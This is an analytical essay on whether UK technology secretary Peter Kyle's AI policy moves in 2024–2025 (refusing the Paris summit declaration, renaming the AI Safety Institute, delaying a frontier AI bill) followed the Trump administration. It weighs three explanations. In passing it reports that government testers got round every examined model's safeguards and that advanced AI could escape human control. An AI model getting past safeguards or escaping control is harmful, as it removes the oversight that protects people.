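# Peter Kyle's alignment of UK AI policy with the Trump administration

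## What Kyle had promised, what changed in Washington, and three explanations

Peter Kyle, a Labour politician, was the United Kingdom's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology from July 2024 to September 2025 and was responsible for British policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Over the following months, Britain declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI testing institute, put off a promised AI law and prepared a technology agreement with the United States. Much press commentary saw these moves as an effort to align British AI policy with Trump's, but the government denied this. "Alignment" here means agreement between two governments' policies, not making AI systems do what people intend.

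Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave Kyle the post on 5 July 2024, the day after Labour won the general election. The date comes from BMBWF's *CV Peter KYLE Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology UK* (2024), a profile from the Austrian education and science ministry. The post put Kyle in charge of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had created in 2023. That same year, Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to monitor the risks of advanced AI and hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). When Kyle took office, AISI was a directorate inside DSIT, so he took charge of it too.

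Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025, and Andy Burnham dismissed him on 20 July 2026, Burnham's first day as prime minister, according to Young (2026) in *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion*. Burnham also abolished DSIT, as Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. The official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* sets out AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

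### Labour's pledges on frontier AI

In opposition in 2024, Kyle wanted binding rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and used the American example to argue for them. On 21 February he told the Commons that all jurisdictions would need mandatory reporting of frontier AI, a point he took from the Conservative government's own white paper, and that the United States and the EU had "already done it" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). That month he also described a statutory code for AI companies. It would have required them to share their test data with the government, tell it when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight, according to the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

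Labour's election manifesto carried a shorter version, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise appears in the chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, a few lines below pledges to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to new data centres. Labour was offering growth and regulation together from the beginning, and acknowledged no conflict between them.

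The first sign of hesitation came within two weeks of the UK general election, before Trump won the US election that November. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's legislative programme, ministers undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models (*The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). Press reports had led people to expect a named AI bill, but none was listed. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke inferred that either the draft was not ready or the government wanted more consultation because it had not settled some of the harder questions.

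On 26 July, Kyle gave some of the missing detail in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024). He promised a "highly targeted" law that would apply to the small number of companies building the most powerful models and create no new rules for those who only use AI. It would also put AISI on a statutory footing, so that a later government could not close it without going back to Parliament. He said a consultation would follow "shortly". At Labour's autumn conference he repeated the promise about AISI, but most of the speech was about growth. In *Peter Kyle MP, Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, speech*, Kyle (2024) compared resistance to new technology with the Victorian law that made a man with a red flag walk in front of locomotives, and said the government's task was to mitigate, upskill, reskill and "regulate when essential".

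Kyle made his most specific commitments on the afternoon of 5 November, while Americans were voting, in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), he promised legislation that would turn the existing voluntary code into law, compelling companies to submit models for testing before release. The legislation would also make AISI an arm's-length body, one that the state funds but ministers do not run day to day. The voluntary code dated from the Bletchley summit, where companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to let partner governments test forthcoming models. Kyle's promise appears to be less than he had wanted in February, because he did not mention a duty to report planned systems, though he may have left it out of a short answer.

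Kyle repeated the pledge publicly at a Financial Times conference on 6 November, as the American election result came in. He said the code was "working, it's a good code", but that the bill would make it legally binding and give AISI independence, all within the next year, according to the newspaper's report, which Slashdot reproduced as *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. He also said that day that Trump's victory should bring Britain opportunities in technology, safety and defence, according to *UK has opportunities in AI and more from Trump's win* (Hersey, 2024).

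Reports differed on how firm the deadline was. The Financial Times reported that Kyle had promised to present the bill in the current parliament, which could have run until 2029. Tech Monitor wrote of the current parliamentary session, a much shorter period. But both reported that legislation would come in the next year, as did the law firm Linklaters in its note *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety*, so it seems fair to hold Kyle to the one-year deadline.

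### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The July statement that promised the law also launched the government's growth plan for AI. Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the state research funder ARIA, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan covering computing power, data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford was to deliver his recommendations by September. On 5 November Kyle was still telling the Lords that the plan would appear shortly, and he presented it to the Commons, with 50 recommendations, on 13 January 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

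These dates matter because critics and defenders of Kyle both appeal to the plan. Kyle commissioned it more than three months before Trump won, so the wish to use AI for growth cannot have been a response to him. The published text is weaker evidence of independence from Trump, since it came out two months after the American election and a week before the inauguration. Only the text addresses how heavily Britain should regulate. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, quote its advice that Britain preserve its advantage "relative to other more regulated jurisdictions" and its description of light regulation as a "source of strength". That need not contradict a narrow law on a handful of companies, but it does make such a law harder to argue for.

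### Washington in January and February 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump cancelled Joe Biden's main AI measure, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. A letter in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms the date. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with another. Kyle almost certainly had Biden's order in mind when he told the Commons that the United States had "already done it". If so, the American half of his precedent had been cancelled by the time he had a bill to bring forward.

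Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. It also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed that policy. The new order did not address foreign governments.

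At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the assembled leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports that he also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that he had previously floated rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's platform X. A European minister could reasonably have concluded that strict AI rules could now harm relations with the United States.

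Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration that same day and renamed AISI three days later.

### Three explanations

The deference explanation is that Britain changed its policy to please the Trump administration, or to avoid provoking it. Critch and Luke, who reject it, describe it as the common account in the media, in which ministers were aligning with Washington on a range of issues to escape tariffs and keep good relations. The explanation has support beyond the closeness of the dates. Kyle told the Lords that the signatories of the voluntary code were the frontier laboratories based in America and DeepMind, which is in London but belongs to Google. A British law on frontier AI would therefore in practice have applied to American companies, which is what Vance was complaining about. Dropping or delaying it would have been an easy concession, since no bill had reached Parliament and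 few voters were waiting for one. Nobody in Washington had to ask for it, because ministers could tell what the administration wanted from Trump's orders and Vance's speech.

That last point makes the explanation harder to test, because the absence of an American request does not refute it. If the explanation is right, though, British changes should follow American signals and concern what Washington had complained about. They should also reverse, or at least soften, if American policy changes, which could happen under the same president. Letters, minutes or briefings showing that ministers weighed the American reaction would be strong evidence for it. American approval alone would not be. In March 2025 Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited the renaming of AISI as evidence that other nations saw the need to "reframe the conversation" as Vance had urged, but a government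 can be persuaded by an ally, or reach the same view separately, without deferring to it.

The government itself gives the independent-choice explanation, that each move followed from British interests in growth and security. Tom Wells, a spokesman for Starmer, said after Paris, "This is not about the U.S. This is about our own national interest". Earlier British policy supports this account. British governments had been reluctant to write AI-specific law for years before Trump's return. Ritchie and colleagues show that by 2022 the Conservatives had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy that left AI to existing regulators, and that even after Bletchley they held back from regulating the development of frontier models. Critch and Luke see British policy as swinging between growth and risk, with an emphasis on growth under Theresa May, more caution under Boris Johnson and Sunak, and growth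 again under Starmer. On that view, 2025 was one more swing, and it had begun before the American election.

If so, the British reasons for each move should be on record before November 2024, or at least follow from positions ministers held then. Britain would also sometimes go against Washington where the two countries' interests differ. A reason that fits an American signal but first appears after it counts against the explanation. The record from 2024 doesn't fully support either side. Kyle put growth first and promised to regulate only when essential, but he also repeatedly promised the AI bill, as late as the day after the American election.

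Critch and Luke present their argument mainly as a case for domestic motives, but it leads towards a third view, the competition explanation. They attribute the light approach to "a keen awareness" that AI companies would be less likely to invest in Britain if it regulated their models more strictly. On this account, Britain was trying to satisfy Silicon Valley rather than the White House, and would have regulated lightly under any American president. Ritchie and colleagues list the weaknesses that would push a government this way: Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight.

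Kyle's evidence to the Lords, given on election day before anyone knew who had won, shows traces of the same thinking. He told the committee that a recent investment summit had secured £63 billion in commitments, of which £24.3 billion related directly to AI. He called the capacity of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google to invest in infrastructure "astonishing" and said that Britain wanted to attract it. One member, Lord Strasburger, asked whether the American giants might "effectively lump us in with the EU regulatory approach" if Britain legislated. Kyle did not answer that part of the question directly, though he said a little later that his approach of working through existing regulators differed from the EU's.

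If the competition explanation is right, ministers should have been cautious about regulation before Trump's victory, and Kyle's successors should be cautious too, because the UK still needed investment after he left. That caution should also be strongest where money is at stake. A company deciding where to build a data centre has good reason to care about a testing law but little reason to care whether a minister signs a summit declaration, so competition should explain the bill and the technology deal better than it explains the refusal in Paris.

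Some of these predictions overlap, so a single fact may fit more than one explanation. In November 2025, two months after Kyle had left DSIT, the government told the Lords that it could not confirm the timing of an AI bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Competition predicts this, but so does deference, since Trump was still president. Caution from before November 2024 is more useful evidence because deference to Trump cannot explain it. However, it does not distinguish competition from independent choice, because a government that wants growth for its own reasons will behave much like one that is courting American investors. Distinguishing those two requires looking at whether ministers gave way on things they had said Britain needed for its own security, such as the law on testing frontier models.

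## Paris and Munich: the unsigned declaration and the change from safety to security

### The declaration and its signatories

The AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the third in the series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. It closed with a short declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in English with a list of signatories.

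The signatories agreed on six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs and growth; sustainability; and closer international cooperation on governance. The declaration required little action from them. Its most concrete items were projects that some governments had already launched, such as a platform for public-interest AI with nine founding countries. On governance, the signatories reaffirmed a commitment under a United Nations agreement to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel. EU governments had approved the text on 6 February as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

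The final list has 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French version, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), matches the Canadian one. Journalists and politicians gave totals from 57 to 61, partly because the French presidency seems to have released an earlier list. That list, attached to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries. It repeats Estonia, omits Cambodia, and includes UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face among the countries.

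### Britain's reasons for refusing

A government spokesperson said on 11 February that Britain "agreed with much" of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. No 10, the prime minister's office, added that the text did not reflect British policy "on opportunity and security" and denied any link with the American refusal, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

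The government also pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The sustainability agreement was the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a group led by France and two UN agencies, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. In March, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI under Kyle, mentioned a third agreement, on AI's effects on the workforce, in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025).

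Both complaints describe the text fairly. On governance, the signatories call for "a global reflection" and take note of discussions elsewhere, without saying who should do what. The declaration does not use the phrase "national security", and the only specific danger in its paragraph on trust and safety is AI's threat to the integrity of information. A footnote in the French release limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, which it describes as the approach of earlier summits. Within that limit, the declaration could still have mentioned criminals using AI to attack computer networks.

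Others who cared about the risks of advanced AI were also disappointed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the leaked draft "a vague, fluffy document bereft of firm commitments". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign it, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. *The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the shift away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, which it associated with Bletchley in particular, though the UK, as Bletchley's host, could reasonably have disagreed.

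It is less clear that these were reasons to refuse. Signing a vague, non-binding text carries little risk for a government, and Britain could have signed while publishing its reservations. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with Britain and the United States, all signed. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, described the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Australian officials evidently did not consider its omission of national security a reason not to sign.

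In September 2024, Britain had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights "alongside the USA and EU", as ministers recalled in the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance*. It therefore made the same choice as Washington on both the convention and the much weaker Paris declaration, which is consistent with following the US. But the convention is also more definite than the declaration, so Britain's choices are also consistent with a complaint about practical clarity.

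### Objections at home

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on trustworthy AI. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he also asked for bolder action against AI-generated misinformation, the one danger the declaration names. Critch and Luke report that many observers saw the refusal as a reversal by a party that had planned to regulate AI.

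Birtwistle's objection is more damaging because ministers had several chances to answer it and did not. On the day, Clark said there were areas of the text "that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). That sounds like an objection to something in the declaration, but the spokesperson had complained about what it left out. In her March answer, Clark said Britain had "worked hard to agree text" but could not reach agreement on every part.

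Members of the House of Lords repeatedly questioned the government about the unsigned declaration. Asked whether the government would suggest amendments, the science minister, Vallance, repeated the two complaints and suggested none (Vallance, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 29 April the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 7 July the Conservative Earl of Effingham asked again why Britain had refused to sign (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

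The government's fullest later defence was a letter of 24 July from Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, in response to Effingham's question. Twycross (2025) repeated the two complaints almost word for word and added that Britain still intended to legislate on AI as part of "a broader global approach to AI security". Neither she, nor Vallance and Clark in their written answers, identified a passage that Britain could not accept or a sentence it had wanted to add, though any omission would have been easy to specify.

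UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, "cautiously" welcomed the refusal to sign the declaration, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". It also doubted that the industry could reconcile environmental responsibility with its need for more energy. One would expect this response from business if the competition explanation is right, but it is weak evidence about ministers' motives, since they had just joined the coalition on sustainability.

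### The American position and Kyle's part

The United States gave no official reason for refusing, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework*. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* cited reports from before the summit ended that American officials disliked the wording, which included "sustainable and inclusive AI". In his speech, Vance complained about excessive regulation, "ideological bias" and censorship, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Britain said the text was too thin, which was nearly the opposite complaint. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that the two governments had refused "for very different reasons". But CSIS relied on the spokesperson's statement for the British side, so its conclusion does not independently support that statement.

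The timing is more awkward for No 10. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), an EU copy of the text dated 7 February, was already marked for adoption with only a small change to the title. The declaration was therefore close to final several days before Vance spoke, so his speech cannot have caused Britain's initial hesitation. American objections were public by Monday 10 February. According to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, Kyle told Politico that day that Britain "was in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French", and called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely". On Tuesday the prime minister's official spokesperson said they "were not aware of the US reasons or position".

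That is hard to believe if taken literally, but the spokesperson may have meant only that Washington had not formally explained its position to London. Kyle's remark suggests that he had the American position in mind during the negotiations, though it does not show that he took instructions from the Americans. It would be surprising if nobody in government had considered that position. The most likely explanation seems to be that Britain had real reservations about the text and that the American refusal made it easier, or more attractive, to act on them.

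Who made the decision is also uncertain. Kyle represented Britain in Paris and Starmer stayed away, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025). But No 10 explained the refusal to the press, and Clark and the communities minister, Alex Norris, defended it. Norris denied siding with the Trump administration and said that ministers "speak as one voice" whoever attends. According to the parliamentary record kept by Beyond the Vote, Kyle mentioned in the Commons on 12 February that he had just returned from the summit, but he talked about how "genuinely excited" the companies there had been about the AI Opportunities Action Plan. His department evidently took part in the negotiations. Refusing a declaration made in the name of national leaders would normally need the prime minister's agreement too, so the episode is better evidence about Starmer's government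 than about Kyle's personal views.

### The Munich speech

Kyle's own views are much easier to find in his speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, where he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the change brought the institute into line with "what most people would expect" such a body to do (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

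He described scientists studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, how attackers could use it against computer networks, and how it "could undermine human control". He said they had found that models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that AISI's testers had found ways round the safeguards of every model they examined.

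Kyle announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes committed with AI, including the creation of child sexual abuse images. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, to assess whether the scientific abilities of frontier models had military uses. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (anyone can download and run an open model). The government would share the test results with allies but not publish them.

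He also said that AISI's staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He then described model testing as "not a barrier to market access" and "not a blocker to innovation".

Several of these lines resemble Vance's Paris speech three days earlier. Vance wanted AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and Kyle said that AISI dealt with neither bias nor speech. Vance asked Europeans to show "optimism, rather than trepidation", and Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Kyle also praised American companies for taking the lead on security risks, and soon afterwards said that Britain must examine models from every country. He may have had Chinese models particularly in mind, since he had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier in the speech. Vance had also warned against technology from authoritarian states.

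The assurance about market access addressed the American complaint that foreign governments were burdening American companies. It was accurate in February 2025, when companies submitted their models voluntarily, but it would have been harder to give under the compulsory pre-release testing that Kyle had promised the Lords in November.

But Kyle sounded nothing like Vance on the dangers of AI itself. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to say that some risks may come "from the models themselves" rather than from people misusing them. He said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". This is the central worry of people who work on AI safety. Kyle raised it in the same speech that announced the removal of "safety" from AISI's name, which suggests he was not only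 trying to please Washington.

That worry was more prominent in some documents than in others. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, covers weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse but does not mention loss of control. In his letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) repeated the point about risks from the models themselves and said that Britain could not afford to ignore them, but left out the word "catastrophic" and the line about market access.

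Kyle also wrote in the letter that his department would continue to deal with bias through its work on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and responsible to use) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways of reducing discrimination by AI. The government was still addressing the subject but saying that it belonged elsewhere. Tellingly, Kyle made this qualification to a British committee chair but not to his international audience in Munich. Someone in Washington who heard only the speech would have thought the change larger than it was.

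### Whether AISI's work changed

The government's position was that AISI would carry on as before. In the press release, Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". But the same release described a new team and a "revitalised" institute. The specific changes it announced were all additions, and neither Kyle nor Hogarth named a project that would close.

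The exception is bias and free speech, where Kyle's statements are hard to reconcile. If AISI had been studying bias, telling it to stop changed its work. If it had not, there was no practical need to rule the subject out, and the sentence is best understood as a message to people who suspected the institute of policing opinions. Hogarth's account suggests that AISI had not been studying bias, in which case we can learn from the passage about the politics of February 2025 but hardly anything about AISI's research.

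The assurances came from people with an interest in stressing continuity, and a government quietly running down part of AISI would have said the same things. Vallance, also a minister answering critics, told the Lords in April that AISI was working on many models and "making its own work open". Spending, staffing and published research would be a better test, especially for work on AI's effects on society and on the technical problem of making AI systems follow human intentions, neither of which was obvious from the new name.

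The vocabulary, at least, did change quickly. On 13 January Kyle told the Commons that the "AI Safety Institute" did "world-class work", according to Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Kyle*. On 11 February a No 10 spokesman, defending the refusal in Paris, still spoke of ensuring "safety is baked into AI from the outset". By July, Twycross was writing that Britain would be a world leader "in AI security". If security had been AISI's focus from the start, ministers could have made their argument for the new name at any time since its creation. They made it three days after Vance's speech. The timing does not prove a connection, and a security conference was a natural place for the announcement, but the timing counts somewhat against the explanation that ministers chose the name independently.

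The competition explanation also has some support. While ministers were presenting AISI as no threat to business, the government announced in the same press release an agreement with the American AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services, and said it would seek more such agreements with leading AI companies.

### The American institute

In June 2025, four months after Munich, the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British name change came first, so Kyle was not imitating the American one.

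But the order of events does not rule out that London was deferring to Washington, since Trump's first measures and Vance's speech had already shown the direction of US policy. The head of the American institute had also stepped down, which left its future uncertain, as Critch and Luke noted. The order of events also does not show that Washington followed London, since the administration had its own reasons for dropping "safety", a word it associated with Biden.

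The two new names also differ in that "security" still refers to protection from danger, while "standards and innovation" does not. If Kyle was trying to anticipate Washington, he was right that it would drop the word "safety", but he kept an institute whose declared purpose was to study what could go wrong.

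## Why the AI bill did not appear

### What the bill would have done

Kyle could rename AISI in a speech, but he needed an Act of Parliament to make it independent of ministers or to compel companies to submit their models for testing before release. The AI bill was supposed to do both. By September 2024, press reports were attributing these two aims to DSIT, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).

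Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*, reported that Kyle told parliamentarians in early December 2024 that developers would face no stricter safety testing conditions than under the voluntary code. Kyle also said he wanted to avoid "over-regulation".

The law would therefore have mattered mostly to a company that wanted to stop keeping its promises. This makes the burden on business a weaker explanation for the delay, though companies might still have worried that a later government would tighten the duty once it was in law.

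Kyle gave that assurance a month after Trump's victory, so he had not dropped the bill as soon as he heard the result. He had described the bill's modest scope to the Lords before the result came in, so the scope was not a response to Trump's win.

### The delay, February to July 2025

On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, the science minister, Vallance, told peers that the government was "continuing to refine the proposals". He said that control of frontier models was the area that neither existing regulators nor the data bill then before Parliament covered (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

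MPs questioned Vallance more closely the next day, as recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025). He said that the government would bring the bill forward and put AISI on a statutory footing, but he could give no dates. The Labour MP Jon Pearce asked whether Trump's cancellation of Biden's AI order had affected the drafting. Vallance replied that there was "no Bill at the moment", only "a series of discussions around what it might look like", which left the question unanswered. He also said it would be "pretty pointless" to end up with "completely bespoke regulation in one country". He said this on the day of Vance's speech in Paris, so he was probably not responding to it.

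On 24 February the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* gave much the same account. Three Labour sources said that the bill, which they had expected before Christmas, would not appear before the summer. Ministers were reluctant to do anything that might discourage investment in AI, particularly by American companies. A government spokesperson replied that regulation was still a priority and that ministers were refining their proposals.

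Onwurah, the science committee's Labour chair, had understood that the bill was "coming soon", but by March she was doubtful. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, quoted her as saying that the committee had asked Vallance whether the lack of a bill was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach to AI. The questions at the February hearing had been milder. Pearce had asked about Biden's order, and Onwurah had asked whether Britain would diverge from the EU, whose rules had been criticised in Paris. She had no party motive for embarrassing a Labour government, but she was raising a suspicion, not reporting inside knowledge.

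In response to her concern, DSIT said that it was "continuing to refine" proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment", and that it would consult the public in due course.

Vallance was a little more specific on 29 April, when he told peers that the consultation would begin later that year and that the bill would look at "artificial general intelligence" (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and at new cutting-edge systems. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, inferred that ministers would hold the bill back for more advanced AI than people had expected. The change may have been smaller than Hersey inferred, since Vallance had already told MPs in February that the law would deal with frontier models "as you go towards artificial general intelligence". But Kyle had promised to make existing agreements about existing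 models binding, which did not need to wait for a new kind of AI.

By June, Kyle was planning a wider bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. Tech Monitor, again drawing on the Guardian, reported that it would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which might not be until May 2026. On 21 July the consultation was still in preparation, and Vallance told peers that "it would be very wrong to try to rush this" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kyle, who had first promised the consultation "shortly" a year earlier, left DSIT about six weeks after Vallance's remarks.

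### How much the unnamed sources can bear

The February report is the most direct evidence that ministers delayed the bill with Trump in mind. The later articles mostly repeat it, so they add little evidence of their own. "Labour sources" could mean ministers, advisers or backbench MPs, some of whom would have known much more about the decision than others.

No bill had appeared by the summer, which is consistent with the sources' timetable. However, Kyle said publicly in November 2024 that he would legislate within the next year, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to publish before Christmas. Perhaps there was a more ambitious internal target, or the sources meant a draft or a consultation paper.

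The motives are less certain than the dates. Someone who had wanted the bill had a reason to blame Washington for its disappearance, and someone who had always disliked it might have found Trump a convenient excuse. The retellings also differ on the motive. Jackson wrote that ministers wanted to please the Trump administration, which roughly fits the deference explanation. City AM put more weight on their fear of deterring American investors, which is closer to the competition explanation. The accounts of three anonymous people are not enough to show which explanation is right.

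The government did not deny either motive in the replies that City AM and Jackson quoted, although No 10 had flatly denied American influence over the Paris decision two weeks before the February report. I would not make much of this, because press offices often avoid engaging with anonymous claims. But DSIT did talk about incentivising investment, which is closer to competition than to deference.

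The report seems to be adequate evidence that some people in Labour thought the American reaction mattered, but it does not show that the bill would have appeared without that reaction.

### Drafting, voluntary testing and copyright

The bill had problems before Trump was elected. In September 2024, contributors to the Tony Blair Institute paper disagreed about what duties, if any, the law should place on developers. They thought that some voluntary commitments would be difficult to turn into legal requirements, and that the government still had to define terms such as "frontier AI". They advised ministers not to rush and to keep British rules consistent with American and European ones as far as possible.

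That advice suggests one way Trump could have delayed the bill without anyone deferring to him. The contributors pointed out that Biden's executive order already applied to leading developers. When Trump cancelled it, Britain lost the American rules that its own were supposed to be consistent with. A minister who, like Vallance, sincerely believed that bespoke national rules were pointless would then have had a reason to wait and see what replaced the American ones.

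Uncertainty about a bill is normally a reason to consult on it, but the consultation was delayed too. A consultation paper would have committed the government to very little. The contributors' answer to Vallance's worry about fast-moving technology was to pass a flexible law and leave technical details, such as which models it covered, to expert bodies. Vallance's case for waiting is a reasonable defence of taking some months longer, but a weaker one of having published neither a bill nor a consultation a year after promising both.

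Ministers were also fairly happy with voluntary testing. Vallance told the MPs how important it was that the big companies "want to work with" AISI, and compulsion might have damaged that relationship. But in July 2025 Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the safety document it had promised to publish with new models, and asked whether this strengthened the case for a law. Vallance described AISI's work with companies but did not answer the question. Kyle had praised the code while promising to make it binding, so satisfaction with it can't be what changed in 2025.

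A dispute over copyright helps to explain why the replacement for the short AI bill would take at least another year, though it came too late to explain why the short bill had slipped in February. The government was at odds with the Lords and with musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney over proposals to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. A government source told the Guardian that the AI bill was a "vehicle" for a solution. Kyle had therefore tied a testing requirement that the main companies already accepted in principle to one of the most bitter arguments in technology policy. If he had thought the testing law urgent, he would probably have kept the two separate.

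Public opinion does not seem to have been an obstacle to the bill. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cited by Tech Monitor, 88% of respondents thought the government should be able to stop AI products that posed a severe risk. The delay may not have helped to attract investment. Steven Farmer, a lawyer quoted by City AM, argued that businesses wanted certainty and that Britain was failing to provide it.

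Drafting trouble probably caused most of the delay in 2024. I find that explanation less convincing for 2025, when the most likely main cause seems to be the government's wish not to deter American AI companies.

### Legislation after Kyle

Kyle's successors did not produce a bill either, and the session that opened with the King's Speech of May 2026 brought no general law on frontier AI. This suggests that the delay was not due to Kyle's personal preference alone.

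On 4 June 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the Lords that the Trump administration had that week issued an executive order "compelling new AI frontier models to be submitted for review" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If she described the order correctly, the United States was doing something close to what Kyle had once proposed, before Britain did. A British government that had held back only to avoid offending Trump could then have revived the bill with little risk. Alexander said that "the UK fears impeding growth", which would be a reason to hold back whatever the United States did.

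Burnham's government, which took office in July, at first gave mixed signals. In September it rejected a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use it elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). A few days later a spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). At Labour's conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

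Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated, because a developer who trained on unlicensed material would risk being sued but would not be banned from developing a model. The argument also has little bearing on Kyle's bill, which mainly concerned models that American companies had built.

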